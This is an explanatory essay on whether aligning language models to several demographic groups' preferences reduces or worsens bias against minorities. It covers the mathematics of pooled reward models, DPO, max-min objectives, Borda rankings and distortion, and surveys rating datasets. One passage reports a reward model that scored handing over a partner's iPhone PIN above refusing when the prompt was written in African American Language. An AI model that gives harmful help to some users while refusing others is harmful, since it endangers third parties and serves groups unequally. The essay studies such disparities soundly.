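# Does aligning AI models to the preferences of several demographic groups reduce or worsen bias against minorities?

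## Preference training, minorities and the two kinds of bias

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Developers then tune them on human judgements of which answers are better. This stage, called preference training, shapes a model's tone, its caution and much of what users notice about it. The people who supply the judgements disagree, partly along lines of age, sex, race, religion, politics and nationality, but the usual procedure combines their judgements into one standard of a good answer. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, and the field of pluralistic alignment looks for alternatives to a single standard because those values differ. Some researchers in the field expect its methods to reduce bias against minorities, while others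 report that the methods help some groups far more than others. They disagree partly because "minority" and "bias" each have more than one meaning.

### How preference training works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a three-step training method that goes back to OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. Developers first show the model roughly ten thousand questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers from the model and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, this covered 33,000 prompts. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually uses only which answer was preferred. That answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be poor. Wu and Bodhwani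 (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out a consequence for small groups, which is that even a diverse set of raters cannot choose a view that appears in none of the candidate answers.

The last step needs a score for every possible answer, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links scores to choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

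$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. The reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns its scores by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average of

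$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

This expression has no term for the person who chose. If 70 percent of judgements favour a blunt answer and 30 percent a gentle one, the best fit scores the blunt answer $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, higher. The gap is the same whether every judge wavers between the two answers or the judges form two camps with firm, opposing preferences.

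Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model it started from, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the two drift apart. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a brake the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

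Their own contribution was a shortcut. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and one can solve this for $r$. The result is $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Because Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, that extra term cancels, and the loss contains nothing but the language model's own probabilities:

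$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one with each update, most strongly when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

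The exact solution also shows that tuning can almost eliminate the answer preferred in 30 percent of judgements. If the starting model gives the blunt and the gentle answer equal probability, the tuned model's odds of giving the more popular one are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. These odds are 7 to 3 when $\beta = 1$, matching the judgements, but about 4,800 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution, but DPO and reinforcement learning are both designed to approach it.

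In 2026 preference training is one of several training stages. Leading developers also run large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. AI models now supply many of the comparisons used in preference training, but according to Lambert, the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset and get most of them from paid professional workers. Outsiders know little about who these workers are. Lambert lists their demographics, and how many people it takes to represent a population, among the field's open questions.

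### Three meanings of "minority"

A minority may be a group with few judgements in the feedback data, a small share of the population, or a disadvantaged position. These often coincide, but not always. Retired people are a large part of many populations but could easily be scarce among paid online raters. The very rich are few and not disadvantaged. Women are about half of humanity but are disadvantaged in many places.

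The two kinds of bias need different remedies. If a group is scarce in the data, developers can recruit more of its members or count their judgements more heavily until the data match the population. This helps little if the group makes up 3 percent of the population, because a representative sample gives its judgements only 3 percent of the total weight. Disadvantage is harder to remedy, because a representative sample also includes any prejudices the majority holds about the group.

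Demographic labels predict people's preferences only loosely. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, clustered raters by the values their judgements implied and found the clusters far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size. A method could therefore protect every demographic group it lists and still override minority opinions within each one.

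### Unequal service and stereotyping

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of how computing researchers classify harm, separates two kinds of harm that are both called bias. Quality-of-service harm occurs when developers optimise a system for the users they have in mind and it performs worse for everyone else. In preference training, this unequal service means that the model matches one group's preferences less well than another's. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups. The review lists six varieties, including stereotyping and demeaning. For example, a language model stereotypes when it writes about women doctors as though "doctor" implied a man, and online advertisements demean Black people when they mention arrests more often beside names common among them. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues,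 2019) defines stereotyping as assigning to all members of a group features that only a few of them share. A broader sense of the word, which also covers demeaning statements, suits language models better.

To measure unequal service, researchers ask a group's members which answers they prefer and check how often the model's choices match theirs. Stereotyping requires a different test, which examines the claims and assumptions about the group in the model's answers, whoever is asking.

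An assistant could serve the speakers of a dialect worse than other users without ever saying or assuming anything insulting about them. This would happen if its reward model had learned almost entirely from standard English and gave low scores to answers in the dialect, including those the speakers themselves think best. A test for stereotypes would not detect the problem. It is just as conceivable that an assistant would give these speakers exactly the answers they like, but take the dialect as a sign of low intelligence when an employer asks it to assess a job interview.

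In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 test items, each a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate them into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They then ran 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy, meaning how often a model gave the better answer the higher score, was about 4 percentage points lower on average for the translated items, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored handing over the PIN higher in the dialect.

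All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals. Results were mixed for pairs of texts written by people, where nine models favoured the dialect version and six the mainstream one, though those texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt attached. The drop in accuracy is clearly unequal service. The lower scores are more ambiguous. Mire and colleagues count them as representational harm too, because they present the dialect as deficient. Whether they also amount to worse service depends on what speakers want. In one study that the paper cites, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. The dialect's speakers are also a minority in two senses, because they are scarce in the data and disadvantaged in society.

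### Four ways to handle several groups

Suppose a developer has to choose one style of answer for two groups, one with 80 percent of the people and the other with 20 percent. Style A satisfies 90 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller. Style B satisfies 70 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller.

Pooling, the ordinary procedure, fits one reward or one model to everyone's judgements together. It favours style A because that style satisfies 76 percent of people overall, compared with 68 percent for style B. There are proofs that a single pooled reward can fail minorities.

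Another option is to give extra weight to whichever group is worst served. In its pure form, the max-min objective, only the lowest result counts, so style B wins by 60 to 20 and the larger group gives up 20 points. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a dial between these two positions. If $u_i$ is the satisfaction of person $i$, the developer maximises

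$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

which is the plain average at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches the lowest individual value as $\alpha$ grows without limit. "Worst served" is not a synonym for "minority", though. If the larger group happens to be doing worst, a max-min objective helps the larger group, possibly at the smaller one's expense.

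A developer can also learn each group's preferences separately, with a reward model for each group or even for each person, and combine the results afterwards. This takes a lot of data per group, which a minority in the data lacks, and the developer must still decide how much weight each group gets. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a system in which a language model generates several perspectives for each demographic group and then merges them with population weights, equal weights or inverse weights. In the example above, population weights again favour style A, while equal weights favour style B by 65 to 55. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

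Steering makes the model answer as a named group would, through an instruction in the prompt or training on that group's answers, so each group can have the style it likes instead of sharing a single answer. But the model has to rely on a label for the group. A demographic phrase in a prompt can trigger an exaggerated association, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels risk hiding differences among the people they describe. Steering might therefore serve a group better while also stereotyping it more.

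### Three aims

A developer can use these methods for different goals. Sorensen and colleagues defined three, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with an invented question about whether a city should expand car-free streets. In this hypothetical city, 50 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change.

- Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, asks the model to present all three positions.
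- Steerable pluralism asks it to follow a stated perspective faithfully. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason consistently from that priority.
- Distributional pluralism asks that its answers, over many runs, split 50, 30 and 20.

A model can meet any of these aims and still treat a minority badly. Covering the range of views protects a small group only if whoever lists the reasonable views includes that group's. Matching the population's spread makes the model express a harmful opinion more often the more popular it is. A close match can also hide omissions. If a group's members split 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers and the model splits 70, 30 and zero, only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one member in ten holds.

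Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist on also asking whether success is defined by the preferences of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. A model can be wrong about two subgroups and still be right on average, because the errors can cancel out. They could classify 29 works on both questions, and counted some works under more than one type of pluralism. They recorded 18 attempts at distributional pluralism, 16 at steerable pluralism and four at Overton pluralism. None of the four Overton attempts checked whether the model covered the views of a particular subgroup.

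### The claim and its rival

The usual argument that serving more groups reduces bias against minorities concerns who the annotators are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that preference training aligns a model with its annotators, so a pool that over-represents some demographics can produce a biased model. It also reports that Collective Constitutional AI, a method that draws a model's written principles from public deliberation, produced a model with lower bias on nine social dimensions and no loss on standard benchmarks. Sorensen and colleagues are more guarded. They think that modelling each judge explicitly could "potentially obtain fairer outcomes", but note that majoritarian ways of combining the judges risk a tyranny of the majority.

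The opposing claim has a milder and a stronger version. The milder version is that these methods help every group but help minorities less, so the gap between the best and worst served groups widens. For example, one group's match with the model might rise from 60 to 80 percent while another's rises from 50 to 55. The stronger version is that these methods leave some minorities worse off than before.

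*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) supports the milder version. The study steered four models towards each of 13 groups of Americans by prompting, by fine-tuning and by DPO (156 combinations). Even with matched training budgets, the models improved more at reproducing some groups' survey answers than others', and these differences were systematic. The groups were defined by politics, gender, education, income and marital status, so the result applies to racial or religious minorities only by analogy. For the stronger version, Wu and Bodhwani offer a mechanism but no measurements. When given a group's name, a model can rely on stereotypes instead of anything the group's members have said.

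The two camps also measure different things. The result on nine social dimensions comes from a test for stereotyped answers, while the match with survey answers measures how well a model serves a group. Both findings could therefore be true of a model that stereotypes a group less than its predecessor did but fits that group's preferences worse.

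## What the mathematics says about pooling several groups' preferences

Take two answers to one prompt, A and B. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons, and its members prefer A with probability $p_u$. With unlimited data, the reward model's average loss on this pair depends on only two things, the score difference $d = r(A) - r(B)$ and the weighted average of the groups' preferences:

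$$L(d) = -\bar p\,\log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u.$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = \bar p$. The pooled reward therefore fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for any number of groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*.

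Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.9, and 20 percent to a group that prefers A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability of preferring A is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the reward difference is $\log(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05. A reward model trained only on the larger group would put A ahead by 2.20, and one trained only on the smaller group would put B ahead by the same amount. The pooled model's prediction is off by 16 percentage points for the larger group and by 64 for the smaller.

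Tuning then acts on that difference, as in the earlier 70/30 example. If A and B start out equally probable, the odds of A become $(0.74/0.26)^{1/\beta}$. At a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives B 26 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B about once in 35,000 answers. The reward model had correctly recorded the disagreement as 26 percent, but tuning with the lower penalty almost eliminated it from the answers.

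### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this preference collapse. With no penalty at all, a split of 51 to 49 is enough to make the tuned model give the more popular answer every time. The penalty prevents that, but it brings in the habits of the starting model. At $\beta = 1$ the tuned model's probability of giving A, when it gives one of the two, is

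$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,\bar p}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,\bar p + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)\,(1-\bar p)},$$

which equals $\bar p$ only if the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. If it gave B 1 percent of the time, the tuned model in the example gives B about 0.4 percent of the time, even though the reward model puts B at 26 percent. But if it gave B 99 percent of the time, the tuned model still gives B 97 percent of the time, against the wishes of most raters. So collapse can erase the majority's answer too. A perfect reward model would not prevent it.

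Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length explain this, because a text's probability shrinks with every word. I would not read too much into the result, since an opinion can be common even when any exact wording of it is very improbable.

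Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. At the optimum, the model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. The plain version ruined OPT-1.3B's writing. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that are plausible under the starting model. It cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 percent on Llama-2-7B and 41 percent on OPT-1.3B.

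That mismatch concerns the reward model, so the experiment did not measure how well any group of people was served. If the two groups' preferences were firm, a model that matched them by splitting its answers 80 to 20 would give a random person their preferred answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a model that always gave A. The smaller group would get its preferred answer 20 percent of the time from the model that split its answers, and never from the model that always gave A.

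### The lower bounds and their assumptions

Chakraborty and colleagues went further and tried to prove a minimum amount by which pooling must fail some group. They assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it multiplies a fixed list of features of each answer by a list of weights $\phi$, and that no answer's feature list is longer than $D$ as a vector. With unlimited data, the pooled weights $\phi^*$ and the group's own weights $\phi_u^*$ satisfy

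$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how unusual group $u$ is. It is the distance between $u$'s preferences and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any of the remaining groups. For a single pair of answers, distance is the difference in the probability of preferring A. In the running example $\epsilon$ is 0.8 for both groups, so $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is 0.64 for the smaller group and 0.16 for the larger, the same as the prediction errors found above.

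The theorem itself concerns the tuned model. It bounds a group's shortfall: the value of the penalised objective, computed with the group's own reward, at the group's ideal model, minus its value at the pooled model. The proof puts the shortfall at no less than a constant times the *square* of the mismatch in weights. Substituting the first bound gives

$$\text{shortfall} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2\,(1-\eta_u)^2}{D^2},$$

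where $\lambda_\psi$ depends on how varied the features are, and $L_\pi$ is finite only if the model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. The published theorem has $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ without the squares. Both factors are at most 1, so the published bound is stronger than this substitution allows. An earlier step also drops the constants that make each model's probabilities add up to one, so even the squared version needs more argument.

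The qualitative conclusion survives, because the shortfall has an exact form. If $\pi_u^*$ is the group's ideal model, rewriting the group's reward in terms of it, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$\text{shortfall of } \pi \text{ for group } u \;=\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u^*).$$

This shortfall is positive whenever the pooled model differs from the one the group would have chosen. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and an even start, the shortfall is 0.10 for the larger group and 1.16 for the smaller one.

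Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is less damning for pooling than its label, "impossibility result", suggests. It compares a shared model with one built for each group alone, and no shared model can match that standard for two groups that disagree. A model that gives A and B with equal frequency falls short by 0.51 for both groups. The proof also defines the minority as the group whose preferences differ most from the others', whatever its size. A small group that agrees with everyone else loses nothing from pooling, however few of its members supply ratings.

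### More than two answers: the Borda count

With three or more answers, one set of scores usually cannot reproduce every pairwise average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted scores instead rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer.

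Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the scores $r$ rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. At the best fit, the average of $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ over the competing answers $z$ equals the Borda count of $y$, and that average rises with $r(y)$.

So pooling can favor the smaller group's first choice over the larger group's, depending on which answers raters compare. Suppose 55 percent of raters rank three answers A, C, B, and 45 percent rank them C, B, A. A beats each rival 55 percent of the time. C beats A only 45 percent of the time but always beats B, so it averages 72.5 percent and has the highest score. If B is left out of the comparisons, A beats C by 55 to 45 and the larger group gets its first choice, even though no rater's opinion has changed.

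Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. That can protect a minority from an answer it hates, but it can also produce answers that nobody much likes. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) construct a case with three equal groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, yet pooling narrowly ranks medium first. They found a similar pattern in rewards estimated from 5,101 people's answers to a Pew survey question about buying electric cars. The Borda winner was no political group's first choice, and modestly changing which options were compared produced a different winner.

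Real training departs from the theorem in ways that matter for small groups. Many developers collect several judgements per pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the 80/20 example, using three random raters per pair would reduce support for B from 26 percent to 17 percent before training began, and more raters would reduce it further. Reward models also cannot score each answer independently, because the same parameters score all of them. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees.

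### Comparisons hide how much people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical college-admissions assistant, most of whose users come from well-off families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so pooling everyone's comparisons trains the assistant to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

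They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Pooling does rank answers by average benefit when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. That condition fails in the Pell Grant case, where the disagreement is about one kind of answer and varies with income.

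Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can get. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had. The setting is one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and benefits between 0 and 1. Each person chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula, $\sigma(s \cdot \text{difference in benefit})$, where $s$ is how decisively people choose. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for $s$, which has nothing to do with the penalty strength.)

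Take a numerical example of their central construction, with $s = 5$. One fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The rest get 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer wins about 99 percent of its comparisons in the first group and 38 percent in the second, so it wins almost exactly half overall. The other answers also tie with one another. From the comparisons alone, the special answer therefore looks like any other, even though its average benefit is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

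If each person gives one comparison, every method therefore has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers, which is about 2.5 at $s=5$ and close to $s/2$ for larger values. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It skips the single score and looks for a model whose answers hold their own, in average comparisons, against those of any rival model.

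Ordinary reinforcement learning from a pooled reward does worse, and so does DPO, which is equivalent to it in this setting. Their distortion is at least about $s$ for large $s$, and it can grow exponentially with $s$ when the model must also stay close to its starting point. The exponential result comes from a constructed case in which most comparisons involve an answer that the tuned model can almost never give, which makes it less alarming. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model.

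Distortion measures how well a method serves users on average, so a low value doesn't guarantee that it serves a minority well. If everyone in the 80/20 example has equally strong preferences, always giving A maximises average utility but matches the smaller group's judgement only 10 percent of the time.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every listed group at once, including overlapping groups. The model has to know which groups a user belongs to, and it may give different groups different answers. The total number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so a smallest group of 1 percent requires about ten times as much data as one of 10 percent. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with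 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

### The max-min objective and the problem of comparing rewards

If users must share one model, a max-min objective is the direct alternative to pooling. Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward $r_u$ for each group and then solve

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

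In the 80/20 example, suppose A is worth $+1.1$ to the larger group and $-1.1$ to the smaller, and B is worth the reverse. Giving A more than half the time makes the smaller group's average value negative, and giving B more than half the time does the same to the larger group. The best policy is therefore 50/50, and if the starting policy is also 50/50, this holds at any penalty strength. The groups' sizes don't affect the result, so it would be the same with a 99/1 split.

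Compared with always giving A, the share of the smaller group's judgements that favour the answer given rises from 10 to 50 percent. The larger group's share falls from 90 to 50 percent, and the overall share from 74 to 50 percent. Whether that is fair is a moral question. The objective also has a technical weakness, because comparisons between answers do not determine the zero point of a group's preference scale.

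Only differences in reward affect choices, so one can add any constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt and fit the data equally well. The constant doesn't change how a weighted average across groups ranks the answers, because it raises every answer's total by the same amount, but it can change the result of a max-min objective, which compares one group's reward level with another's.

Change the example so that the smaller group favours B by only 60 to 40, a reward difference of 0.41 instead of 2.20. Two conventions for the zero look reasonable:

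- If each group's rewards average zero over the two answers, the max-min policy is still 50/50.
- If each group's least-liked answer counts as zero, and the penalty is negligible, the max-min policy gives B 84 percent of the time. The smaller group can never get more than 0.41, so it looks badly served almost whatever the model does.

Under the second convention, most of the answers go to a small group that barely has a preference, although the data are the same. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Under mild conditions, a weighted average (plus a constant) is the only way to combine the groups' rewards that ranks answers identically for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. They note that this rules out max-min.

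Averages have a milder form of the same problem, since they need a common unit but not a common zero. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in their implicit choice of unit. A developer could at least set a definite zero by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model, but that choice treats the starting model's existing biases as the fair baseline.

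Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer cannot distinguish indifferent raters from two firmly opposed camps if each rater makes only one comparison, but can, under mild conditions, if each makes two. The second comparison helps show who disagrees with whom, but the developer still has to decide how much one group's loss counts against another's.

### When one group's preferences are hostile to another

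None of these formulas depends on what A and B contain. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a small religious group, where A is a harmless joke and B is a demeaning one. The religious group makes up 10 percent of raters, a group hostile to it makes up 20 percent, and the other 70 percent have no stake. The hostile group prefers B with probability 0.9, and everyone else prefers A with probability 0.9.

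These are the numbers of the running example, so the results carry over. With an even start and $\beta = 0.1$, pooling produces the demeaning joke about once in 35,000 answers. The max-min objective, with rewards that average zero, produces it half the time. The max-min objective succeeds by the measure of unequal service, because the worst-served group's match rises from 10 to 50 percent and the gap between groups closes. But stereotyping rises from almost none to half of all answers, and the religious group's own match falls from 90 to 50 percent.

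The effect reverses when the majority is hostile. If 80 percent of raters preferred the demeaning joke, pooling would produce it almost every time, while a max-min objective would produce it half the time. So serving more groups reduces stereotyping when the prejudice is widespread, but can increase it when only a small faction holds the prejudice and pooling would have outvoted it. Data on real feedback is needed to determine how often each case occurs.

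The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others should get. He objected that counting external preferences lets some people's contempt reduce what others receive. The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up everyone's utility but wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Harsanyi's theorem on adding up preferences fits most naturally with preferences about one's own welfare, while the preferences that alignment methods collect can be of any kind.

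Filtering out hostile preferences, the most obvious reply, is difficult because comparison data don't show why a rater chose one response over another. One rater may choose the demeaning joke out of contempt, and another because it has the better punchline. A crude filter for external preferences could also remove the religious group's objection, since that too is about what the model says to other people. Somebody has to judge which preferences count, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that social choice methods seem unable to settle such questions of standing.

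Another reply is to set a floor under each group's welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers several such floors, including a rule that nobody may end up worse off than under a random model. If that rule is applied to this one prompt, it stops the developer from reducing how often the model tells the demeaning joke. A random model tells it half the time, so telling it any less often puts the hostile group below its floor. The floor works better if it covers everything a group uses the model for. The hostile group can then benefit enough from recipes and homework help to stay above its floor even if the model refuses to tell the joke.

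A developer can also rule out demeaning answers first, then balance the groups' preferences only among the remaining answers. Shirali and colleagues allow for something like this when they say broadly accepted standards of truth or safety may matter more than individual preferences. I think this is the most workable reply, but people would then dispute who writes the rule, and a majority could write one that bans the minority's own way of speaking.

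Giving each group its own answers does not solve the problem. The guarantee of Brodkey and colleagues covers only the benefit people get from the answers they receive. A model could tell the hostile group demeaning jokes and still score perfectly for every group, because the people demeaned would never see the jokes.

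## Surveys of what different groups want from a model

The 80/20 example gave two groups almost opposite preferences. Real demographic groups may differ much less, and developers can only find out by asking enough members of each.

### Which groups differ, and which are too small to tell

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations. Other people had held these conversations to try to provoke harmful replies. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, 104 remained: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Most such projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

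*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Seventy percent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the white raters. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible, but the gap could also be due to chance. With about two dozen raters in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large in one of every few dozen conversations, and this example was picked from 350.

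Their main analysis is more reliable. It adds 990 conversations rated by people in India and the US, bringing the total to 252 raters. Race alone had no clear effect on the ratings when other characteristics were held constant, but combinations of race and gender did. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to rate a conversation "safe", while East Asian women's odds of rating one "unsafe" were about half those of white men. A developer who checked race and gender separately could miss both patterns. Age also affected the ratings, but the direction is unclear. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a figure caption.

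These data include very few raters from the smallest groups. Ten were Indigenous, and four were Middle Eastern or North African. To protect anonymity, the researchers merged those four with three others into a category called "Other". The odds of withholding a "safe" rating were 2.6 times as high in this category as among white raters. This was the only clear effect of race alone, but seven people with no shared background can't represent any group.

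*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held with 21 models on topics they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Rankings differed by region, with one model seven places higher among participants from Africa than it was overall, and another seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation is noise, because the top ten also changed order across random samples of 100 people.

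Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small panel picking one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their US sample and chose the model those people rated highest. All-white panels tended to choose models with a higher average rating across the whole population than representative panels did, but these models served non-white people worse. This inequality came purely from who was on the panel, and the population average hid it. No model suited a majority, since even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when its answer was among those they compared.

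PRISM also has too few participants in many groups for finer comparisons. It includes 122 Black participants but only 31 Muslims, 21 non-binary people, 14 Middle Eastern or Arab people, eight Indigenous people, five Hindus and four Sikhs. In its "Middle East" regional category, 94 percent of participants are from Israel. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the statistical power to test such sparse groups.

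### Models' answers vary less than people's preferences

Recruiting more people would not widen the set of answers they can choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow that set is. They surveyed 15,000 adults through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and picked the best of four answers.

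The researchers had selected three of the four answers to differ in values. In most sets, these answers differed along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, participation). Answers scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 if balanced and 1 at the opposite end. A person's score was the average over the answers they chose.

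People's scores varied widely within every country. Almost all of the 21 models, answering the same requests in English, scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two scales. Only 41 percent of people's scores were at or above the lowest model scores on both scales. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The 41 percent figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. That reply was one of four answers in each set, and people chose it 61 percent of the time in the US and 35 percent in India, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. With those choices included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though a substantial share in each country still falls on the survival side.

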